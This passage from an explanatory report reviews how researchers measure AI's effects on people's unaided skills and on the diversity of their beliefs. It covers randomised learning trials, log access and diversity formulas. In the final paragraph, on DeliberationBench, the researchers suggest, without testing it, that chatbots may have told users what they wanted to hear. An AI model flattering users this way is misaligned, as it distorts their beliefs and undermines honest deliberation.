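Outside researchers can run some of these tests without the developer's permission, because a browser extension can hide or rewrite part of a web page before the user sees it. Agarwal and Sen built one that removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. They studied 1,065 people in the United States over two weeks in early 2026, randomly assigning 36 per cent to have the Overviews hidden and 36 per cent to ordinary search. On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they saw it and 0.61 when the extension hid it. In June, the researchers revised the reduction in clicks from 38 to 39.8 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. Hiding the Overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

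As with the analyst's logs, fewer clicks don't necessarily mean that people became less careful, and the study did not test anyone's reasoning. With about 383 people in each of the two groups, a test of unaided reasoning could have detected a difference of about 0.20 SD, equal to ten years of drift at 0.02 SD a year.

The same technique could test design choices in chatbots. An extension might hide an answer until the user has typed a first attempt, or remove flattering phrases from the reply. It could not change how the developer trained the model, and a desktop extension would not work in a phone app. Participants may also work around a change they dislike. Agarwal and Sen redirected every search by a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many participants in that group dropped out, and others installed extensions to bypass the redirect, so the results for those who stayed are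 hard to interpret.

In Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the two researchers explain that they would have preferred an experiment on millions of users with Google's cooperation, but did not have that access. A study of a thousand volunteers scattered across a country also cannot detect spillovers, because hardly any of their friends and colleagues are in it.

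### Independent access to logs

Developers' logs could show which model version each person used, which features were on and what the system wrote. With a public, dated record of changes, outside researchers could check whether behaviour shifts when a new version arrives and whether a control condition changed partway through a trial. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shifts in behaviour around releases of GPT models. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes at Facebook, and that platforms have no equivalent of the preregistration expected of researchers. They argue that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could support independent audits if governments enforced them properly.

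The terms on which researchers get access to data also matter. In the 2020 project, the academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta and could publish without its approval. But Wagner, an independent observer of the project whom Munger quotes, called this "independence by permission" because Meta had to agree to the collaboration.

Researchers could not attribute a change to one system from logs alone. One company's logs omit a person's use of other assistants, and no company's logs contain scores from unaided tests. Linking logs to test results requires consent, and conversations can identify people even after researchers remove their names. Logs would be most useful alongside a randomised release. If a developer introduced a feature in randomly chosen towns first, researchers could compare unaided scores between towns with and without the feature, including the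 scores of people who never use the product. The comparison would end when the feature reached the remaining towns, so the developer would have to delay the full release long enough for researchers to detect a slow change.

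## Tests taken after the AI is removed

Studies that use randomised releases, holdouts or browser extensions all require an outcome to compare, and the most direct one is how people perform without the AI. This result is easy to misread, because people nearly always do worse without a useful tool.

### Two gaps

That drop is easily confused with a different quantity:

aided gap = a person's score with AI − the same person's score without it

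exposure gap = unaided score of people who have used AI − unaided score of people who have not

The aided gap measures how much the tool helps. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the exposure gap measures how using the tool affected people.

Suppose the transport analyst and her colleagues average 80 points on a memo-writing test with their assistant and 60 without it. A similar department that has never had an assistant also averages 60. The aided gap is 20 points and the exposure gap is zero. A newspaper could accurately report that the analysts' scores fall by a quarter when they lose their assistant, even though using it has not made them less skilled. If a better model then raises their aided average to 90, the aided gap grows to 30 points and they look more dependent, but their unaided average is still 60.

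A study of drift has to measure the exposure gap, because the aided gap can also be small when the effect is large. If the assistant had taught the analysts so well that they averaged 75 without it and 80 with it, the aided gap would be only 5 points, but the exposure gap would be a gain of 15.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an exposure gap in three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems online. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they did the last three problems alone. The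 control group did all 15 alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. Since there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

The AI group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could meet the second requirement by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. This difference alone could explain the gap in scores. If the 43 would have solved 10 per cent of the last three problems, including them would lower the control average from 74 to 57 per cent.

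Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Its 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded about 12 per cent of each group based on those problems and the attention check. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the test. The third experiment used a similar design with 201 people and reading questions about pairs of short texts.

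| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group and control | Difference in SD (95% confidence interval) | Skipped, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% and 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% and 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% and 1% |

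The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate because it was the largest and fixed the exclusion problem. The difference in skipping in that experiment was not statistically significant. In all three experiments, skipping can account for only about half of the gap in problems solved, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers.

After the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they had not used the AI. These groups solved 65, 76 and 89 per cent of the test problems, respectively. People chose how to use the AI, so the scores do not show that asking for answers was harmful or that asking for hints was harmless. Those who did not use it scored 12 points higher than the control group, who had no AI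 either, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the beginning, but such a short test could miss a real difference.

### Frustration or missed practice

Ten minutes with a chatbot can't plausibly erase what an adult knows about fractions. One rival explanation is that losing a helpful tool in the middle of a task annoys people, or makes the remaining work feel harder by contrast. The control group also lost a sidebar, but this only partly addresses that explanation. The change on the screen was the same, but three solutions they had already read, or a list of test-taking tips, are much easier to lose than an assistant that supplies every answer.

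Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels like more effort. This is close to the rival explanation, irritation, and the two differ mainly in how long the effect should last. Irritation would probably be gone by the next morning, while changed expectations might persist. The experiments can't distinguish the two, because everyone took the test immediately after the AI was removed.

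Missed practice could also contribute. By the time of the test, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had copied most of their answers. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, which favoured anyone who had worked it out a few minutes earlier. If missed practice explains the result, the AI group missed a chance to refresh a skill rather than losing it.

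Small changes to the design would help separate these explanations. If researchers switched people from fractions to reading when they removed the AI, frustration would carry over to the new task, but missed practice at fractions would not. A second test the next day would show whether the effect outlasts the session, and paying for correct answers would show how much of it comes from unwillingness to try without a reward.

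### Four maths sessions in Turkey

A school trial provides some of this evidence, because its exam counted towards students' grades. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the trial, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

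The researchers varied only what students could use during the practice period. Some classes used their books and notes, some used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some used GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
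| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These scores are adjusted for differences such as earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The confidence interval for that effect, roughly −0.11 to +0.08 SD, rules out a large gain or loss.

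The GPT Tutor result is evidence against frustration as the main cause of the lower exam scores. GPT Tutor users lost far more help when the exam began than GPT Base users did, so frustration should have lowered their scores at least as much. The result is weaker evidence against a changed standard of effort, because students who received hints still had to work for their answers.

GPT Base was correct only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often. They argue that students did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch, rather than because of its errors. Their estimates offer some support for this. On problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss was still 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the overall loss, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

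The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

### After 45 days

The exams in Turkey came directly after practice, so they could not show whether the difference lasted. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence with either ChatGPT or traditional sources. A surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions followed 45 days later. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5 per cent correctly and the other group 68.5 per cent, a difference of 0.68 SD with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.12.

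The ChatGPT group also reported studying less, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduces the difference in test scores from 11 points to 6.5. If the adjustment is right, about two-fifths of the loss came from studying less. But the adjustment may be wrong, because students decided how long to study after learning their group, and those who stopped early may have differed in other ways.

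Thirty-five of the 120 students did not take the test. Nearly equal numbers left each group, but the students who left one group may have differed from those who left the other. Barcaui did not check whether students in the traditional group avoided AI, and most of them already used it often. If some used it anyway, the true effect could be larger than the estimate. The test also covered all the topics in the study, although each student had presented only one.

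Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but nobody took a test on the day the learning ended. For his forgetting curves, he assumes that both groups started at 100 per cent. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place.

### A gain that lasted a week

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the laboratory sessions allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account, and the other half prohibited AI. All students then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

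AI access raised the share of correct answers on the first test from 56.3 to 63.0 per cent, or 0.27 SD. On the second test, which was longer, it raised the share from 49.5 to 54.6 per cent. This gain was about a quarter smaller in percentage points but was also 0.27 SD, because scores varied less between students on the second test. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from just above zero to about 0.5 SD.

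Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the cheating could explain about a third of the gain, leaving roughly 0.18 SD.

The second essays provide some evidence about reasoning as well as factual knowledge. Students who had been allowed AI a week earlier scored 0.30 SD higher for style and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. Their scores for accuracy, evidence and organisation were also higher, but not significantly. The essays show little sign that students had merely picked up a chatbot's way of writing, which could also explain the higher style scores. Software that detects AI-generated writing flagged the two groups' second essays equally often, and their sentences were about equally easy to read.

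Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission test scores gained only about 0.05 SD. Students with AI access estimated its effect fairly accurately, at 3.8 percentage points when the true gain was 5.1. Students without access guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25 points.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Task during AI access | Time of unaided test | Effect on unaided score (SD) |
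|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fraction practice | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading questions | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Maths practice | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Maths practice with hints | Same session | −0.01 |
| Barcaui | Preparing a presentation | After 45 days | −0.68 |
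| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Immediately and after a week | +0.27 both times |

The timing of the test explains little about whether a study found a loss or a gain. Losses appeared both immediately and after 45 days, and the Middlebury gain appeared both immediately and after a week. A delayed test is still more informative because it shows whether an effect outlasts the session.

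The task probably matters more. Students practise fractions by working out the answers, so an AI that supplies the answers removes the practice. At Middlebury, drafting the essay left students less time to understand the topic. With AI, they spent less of the 35 minutes writing and more of it reading and searching. But the reading experiment by Liu and colleagues and the Brazilian trial, in which students also researched a topic, do not fit a simple division between practising a skill and learning facts.

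The best evidence on how the type of AI help affects later test scores comes from Turkey, because Bastani and colleagues decided which chatbot students used. An ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but one that gave hints did not. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to compare students who had AI explain things with students who had it do the work. On a test a week later, the first group scored 0.29 SD higher than students without AI, and the second group scored 0.19 SD higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and students had chosen how to use AI. Contractor and Reyes also cite a field study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores, mostly among students who appeared to have had it do their homework.

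Study time could account for much of the difference between the Middlebury and Brazilian results. The Middlebury students spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, because they were in a laboratory with little else to do. The Brazilian students worked at home, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. AI could therefore increase what people learn per hour and still reduce what they learn overall. Contractor and Reyes make the same point and do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

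Across 13 other randomised experiments, they calculate an average gain of 0.18 SD on tests taken without AI. Many of those experiments used AI tutors designed by researchers or teachers, so the average is a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots affect learning in everyday use.

### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) looked for an effect in brain activity as well as behaviour. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions: 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. Eighteen of them took part in a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) describes the study and criticises it in detail.

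Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and connectivity is a statistical measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These differences did not completely disappear when the group wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt", according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use.

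Most of these findings come from people who were using ChatGPT at the time. Weaker connectivity during aided writing can show that people worked differently, but not that they have become less able to write or reason alone.

Only the fourth session tests the effect of earlier exposure. If its 18 participants were evenly divided, each group had nine, and the smallest detectable difference between the groups would be about 1.3 SD. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the study as a whole needed about 159 people. They also point out that participants were writing on topics they had already seen, which could change their brain activity. No group wrote unaided for a fourth time, so the design can't separate the effect of past ChatGPT use from that of a familiar topic.

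Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. The study's researchers counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a shift of attention, a different strategy or less motivation. The study's researchers may also have run up to 1,000 statistical tests, and they did not clearly explain how they corrected for the number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 false positives if the groups did not differ.

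The behavioural results are not much firmer. People who used a search engine could quote from their essays as well as those who used no tool, which does not fit the idea that delegating more always leads to more debt. People may also struggle to quote a sentence because they did not write it, even if they understand the argument. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

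Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed, and that its authors had warned that it was small and used only one type of task. It also mentions a forthcoming experiment on AI and writing that will study 160 students using eye-tracking and brain imaging. If that experiment compares two groups of 80, it could detect a difference of about 0.44 SD in an unaided test score.

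### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues warn that if their findings hold over longer periods, the cumulative effects of daily AI use could be profound and difficult to reverse. They say they do not know whether the effects build up or fade. The size of the long-run effect depends almost entirely on which of these happens.

Suppose a person uses AI every day, each session lowers her unaided score by 0.20 SD, and a fixed share of the accumulated loss remains the next day. Her loss immediately after a session eventually settles at

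long-run loss = loss from one session / (1 − share that remains until the next)

Suppose a person uses AI once a day, and each session lowers her score by 0.20 SD. If the loss disappears overnight, she is never more than 0.20 SD down, and only just after using AI. If half of it remains each day, her loss settles at 0.40 SD. If 90 per cent remains, it settles at 2 SD, which would put an average person below about 98 per cent of the original population. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because nobody took a second test. If the whole loss remained each time, she would be 2 SD down after ten days. Nothing like that has happened to the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, so either most of the effect must fade or later sessions must do less harm than the first.

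Applied to the Middlebury result, the same arithmetic gives an implausibly large gain. About three-quarters of the original gain remained after a week, so weekly sessions would eventually produce a gain of more than 1 SD. This assumes that gains build up across sessions, which would happen only if students kept returning to the same topic or were learning a general skill. Knowing about gene editing does little for a test on carbon capture, and the tests could not show whether students were learning a general skill.

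Results from longer exposure help check such calculations. The ALEKS data suggested a fall of about 0.16 SD over almost three years, which is smaller than the fall after ten minutes in the fractions experiment. The students and tests were too different for a direct comparison, but the figures don't support the idea that brief losses simply add up.

None of these trials measured general reasoning after months of regular AI use. The Turkish trial ran during one semester, but students used the chatbots in only four sessions, and the exams covered what they had just practised. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week trial of chess training, but it compared two ways of delivering AI advice, which can't show how either compares with having no AI.

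To measure the long-run effect directly, a trial would give some students AI for a semester, withhold it from others, and test everyone's reasoning on unfamiliar material several weeks after access ended. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would require about 1,570 students in each group, or fewer with a good baseline test. Keeping the control group away from AI for a semester would probably be harder than recruiting them, because many students already use it. More than 80 per cent of Middlebury students were using AI when the experiment there began.

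## How to put a number on the diversity of beliefs

Several formulas for belief diversity can show whether a population's beliefs are becoming more alike, which tests of unaided performance cannot do because they measure people one at a time. However, the formulas sometimes give conflicting results about whether diversity has risen or fallen. The result also depends on whose beliefs researchers compare, which questions they choose, whether they record positions or reasons, and how they define the distance between two beliefs.

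### Whose beliefs, on which questions

Suppose every transport analyst in one city opposes a congestion charge because it is unfair to poor drivers, and every analyst in a second city of the same size opposes it because it would hurt shops. They all start using the same assistant, and each city ends up evenly split between the two reasons. Analysts within each city now differ more than they did, but the two cities have the same mix of reasons. A national survey would show neither change, because the two reasons are equally common before and after.

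*How to partition diversity* (2014) develops measures that separate diversity within groups from diversity between them. In this case, total diversity is the diversity within each city multiplied by the diversity between cities. The total stays at two reasons, but it is 1 × 2 at first and 2 × 1 afterwards. A study that reported only the total would miss the change, and one that looked only within each city would find only a gain.

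The choice of questions matters as much. Analysts who converge on the year another city introduced its charge have probably just looked it up, but the explanation is less obvious if they converge on whether a charge is fair. Researchers can report factual and contested questions separately, and fix the list in advance so that they cannot choose questions after seeing which answers changed.

### Positions or reasons

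People can reach the same conclusion in different ways. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know many others. The paper measures diversity as coverage, the portion of all valid answers that a system produces. This works when someone can list the valid answers, as with the famous physicists on a Wikipedia page, of whom the models named about 6 per cent. It doesn't work for reasons to oppose a road charge, because nobody has a complete list of the valid ones.

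People's reasons can converge while their positions stay divided. Suppose 50 analysts support the charge and 50 oppose it, and each side is split evenly among five reasons of its own. If the assistant's summaries lead each side to settle on one reason, the number of reasons falls from ten to two, but a poll of their positions still shows an even split.

A survey can detect this only if it asks about both people's reasons and their conclusions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses a suitable format, though its respondents are AI agents. They rate their agreement with each of several considerations and rank the policy options, before and after a discussion. A survey of people would also need an open question, because a fixed list of considerations will miss any reason the researchers did not think of.

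### Variance, entropy and the effective number of positions

The simplest measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the SD. It requires positions that lie on a scale. Shannon entropy needs only the share p of people who hold each position:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is zero if everyone agrees, and rises as people spread more evenly over more positions. Its units are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it to an effective number:

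effective number of positions = e^entropy

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number of positions as the number of equally common positions that would be just as diverse. If 100 people are spread evenly over five positions, the entropy is 1.61 and the effective number is 5. If 60 of them hold one position and 10 hold each of the other four, the entropy falls to 1.23 and the effective number to about 3.4.

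The table compares four ways in which 100 people might choose among five positions, from 1 (no charge) to 5 (a very high charge).

| People at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Variance | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.0 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 10, 10, 60, 10, 10 | 1.0 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.0 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

If the population moved from the first row to the last, the variance would double while three of the five positions disappeared. This is polarisation, and a study that used only the variance would report it as a gain in diversity. The effective number ignores how far apart the positions are, so it is the same in the second and third rows.

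The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare positions. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by the mathematician Tom Leinster, describes the family. Order 0 counts every position equally, order 1 is the exponential of entropy, and order 2 is 1/Σp². For the 60-10-10-10-10 split, these give 5, 3.4 and 2.5. A population divided evenly among three positions scores 3 on all of them, so it is less diverse than the 60-10-10-10-10 population by orders 0 and 1 but more diverse by order 2. Reporting several orders shows whether a result depends on the rare positions, which may be the first to disappear.

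### Unequal samples

Small samples miss rare positions, which makes the estimate of entropy too low. Suppose people have 50 equally common reasons for their views on the charge. A sample of 100 people would give an effective number of about 38 on average, and a sample of 1,000 would give about 49. If a study expanded from 100 participants to 1,000, reasoning would seem to have become much more varied even if nobody's reasons had changed.

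Equal sample sizes do not fully solve the problem, because the error is larger for the more diverse population. With 100 people sampled from each, a population with five equally common reasons scores about 4.9 and the one with 50 scores about 38, so the second appears less than eight times as diverse when it is actually ten times as diverse.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, deal with this by comparing samples that are equally complete. They estimate completeness, or coverage in a second sense, from the number of rare answers:

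coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of answers, f₁ is the number of reasons that occur exactly once, and f₂ is the number that occur exactly twice. If 100 answers include 20 reasons that occur once and 10 that occur twice, coverage is about 0.80, so the reasons already found account for roughly 80 per cent of what people in the population would say. If another year's sample has a coverage of 0.95, the researchers discard answers from it at random until its coverage falls to 0.80, and then compare the two samples.

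### Distance between beliefs

Entropy treats any two different answers as completely different. If a researcher codes "it hurts poor drivers" and "it burdens low earners" as separate reasons, a population split evenly between them has an effective number of 2, although everyone has much the same idea. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists properties that ecologists want in a diversity measure, including two that address this problem. Merging identical types should leave diversity unchanged, and making types more similar should lower it.

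Rao's quadratic entropy, which ecologists use to compare communities of species, takes distance into account:

Q = Σ Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

The sum covers every pair of positions i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Q is the average distance between the beliefs of two people drawn at random. If half the analysts hold one reason and half hold another, two random analysts differ half the time. Q is then 0.05 if the reasons are near-synonyms with a distance of 0.1, and 0.45 if they are unrelated with a distance of 0.9.

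*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that Q equals twice the variance if the distances are squared differences on a scale. With that choice of distance, Q therefore rises under polarisation, like the variance. If every pair of different positions has a distance of 1, Q is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree.

For open-ended answers, researchers usually take the distances from text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The diversity measure is then

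mean embedding distance = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

Measuring diversity with embeddings takes little work and needs no coding of answers by hand, but it relies on the embedding model's measure of similarity, which may not match the researcher's. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" in the original sentence gave about 0.81. By this measure, people who contradict each other are closer than people who make two separate claims.

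The problem extends beyond odd examples. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three embedding models found arguments for or against given claims. Of the arguments the best model retrieved, 39.7 per cent were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2 per cent, but on another set of arguments it raised the share that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. An older proposal, *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020), bases distance on whether two opinions are favourable or unfavourable towards the subjects they discuss.

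Wright and colleagues split each text into separate claims instead of using distances. They group two claims only if each implies the other, then compute the effective number of groups. This method left some claims on their own that belonged in a group (about 14 per cent, by their automated check), which makes diversity look higher than it is. Grouping by embedding similarity missed only 0.4 per cent, but the claims in each group had less in common. Their claim-based measure showed a rise in the diversity of AI models' answers over several years, but most of it disappeared when they used mean embedding similarity on the same answers.

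If researchers change embedding models partway through a long study, the scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, because the two models' distances will differ even for identical texts. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original answers and recalculating every year's score with one model.

### A tree of concepts

Qiu and colleagues introduced lineage diversity to study the messages people send to chatbots. It uses a tree of concepts so that near-synonyms do not count as different ideas. A language model extracts the concepts that each conversation mentions or implies, and a clustering program arranges them by the similarity of their embeddings. Specific concepts are at the ends of the branches, and broader groups are nearer the root. *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) describes how ecologists do something similar with evolutionary trees.

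To compare two concepts, one finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number in that branch, then

lineage diversity = [log T − log(average of T/B)] / log T

The average is over random pairs of mentions. The score is 0 if every mention is of the same concept, since B is then always 1. The score would be 1 if every pair met only at the root.

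Take a tree of eight reasons about the congestion charge:

- **Money:** "hurts poor drivers" and "burdens low earners" form one pair, and "costs shops trade" and "drives shoppers away" form another.
- **Health:** "cleaner air" and "less pollution" form one pair, and "fewer crashes" and "safer streets" form another.

Suppose half the analysts mention "hurts poor drivers" and the other half mention "burdens low earners". Two random mentions are identical half the time, which makes T/B 8/1 = 8. The other half of the time they differ and meet in a branch of two, which makes T/B 8/2 = 4. The average is 6, so lineage diversity is (log 8 − log 6)/log 8 = 0.14. If the second half mentioned "cleaner air" instead, different mentions would meet only at the root, where T/B is 1. The average would then be 4.5 and lineage diversity would be 0.28. The effective number is 2 in both cases.

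An even spread over all eight reasons scores only 0.56, because random pairs in such a small tree are often identical or closely related. The formula also weights exact repeats heavily. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts. In a tree of that size, a set of messages would score only about 0.45 if one pair in a thousand were identical and every other pair met at the root. A few popular topics could therefore lower the score sharply while most of the conversation remained varied. The tree is also built from embeddings, so it may place "the charge is fair" next to "the charge is unfair".

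### Independence of judgement

None of these measures shows whether people make the same mistakes. That matters when a group pools its judgements, because averaging cancels errors only if they differ. If n people make errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

effective number of independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 people and r = 0.05, the result is about 17. Raising r to 0.10 reduces it to about 9. Recruiting more people hardly increases the result, since it can't exceed 1/r, which is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second. The denominator is the same factor that increased the sample size when researchers randomised whole schools.

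Suppose 100 analysts forecast how much a charge would reduce traffic, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1 point. If the correlation r between any two analysts' errors is 0.05, the average is typically off by 2.4 points, and at r = 0.10 it is off by 3.3.

A shared assistant could raise r without making the forecasts look more alike. If it led every analyst to forecast 5 points too high, the spread of their forecasts would stay the same, and only a comparison with the outcome would reveal the shared error. Estimating r therefore requires many questions with known answers. With 40 questions, the correlation between two people's errors has a standard error of about 0.16. Averaging over many pairs of people reduces this, but by less than if every pair had answered different questions.

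### When convergence is learning

A diversity score may fall by the same amount whether people learn something or come to share a mistake. For example, analysts who disagreed about traffic might read a good new study and settle on a more accurate forecast. They might also settle on the same wrong forecast, in which case the group has lost the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake.

On questions with known answers, researchers can look at accuracy and independence together. Suppose an assistant halves the variance of each analyst's error but raises r from 0.05 to 0.10. The typical error of the group's average then falls from 2.4 to 2.3 points, because the gain in individual accuracy just outweighs the loss of independence. If r rises to 0.20 instead, the error grows to 3.2 points, even though every analyst has become more accurate.

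Agreement and confidence are poor substitutes for checking the answers. Qiu and colleagues model people who estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI. The AI learns from their beliefs, but they treat its answers as independent evidence, so they unknowingly count their own opinions twice. Whether they reach the truth depends on

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

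Everyone eventually converges on the true value if this product is 1 or less, and on a false one if it is above 1. Either way, the group ends up in confident agreement. With 100 users, the limit for convergence on the truth is a trust of 0.1 in each direction, meaning that each side treats the other's beliefs as a tenth as precise as claimed. The basic model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which could pull people back towards the truth.

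An experiment can also test whether beliefs converge because of the evidence. Researchers could give some analysts an assistant that summarises the studies accurately and others one that reverses the findings, then tell the second group what the studies actually found. If both groups adopted their assistant's conclusion equally readily, the convergence would reflect trust in the assistant more than the quality of its evidence.

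### Deliberation as a standard

Many policy questions have no known answer to compare people's beliefs against. For these, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the influence of AI with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again. People who disagree about a policy might still accept this as a fair way to change one's mind.

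In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, climate, voting and chatbot design. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online, who each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and a control group talked to it about travel. According to the supplement, the only standing instruction for the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

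Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. The six models had similar effects. The average person's rating moved by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though some of this is probably retest noise.

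On the political proposals, the spread (SD) of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

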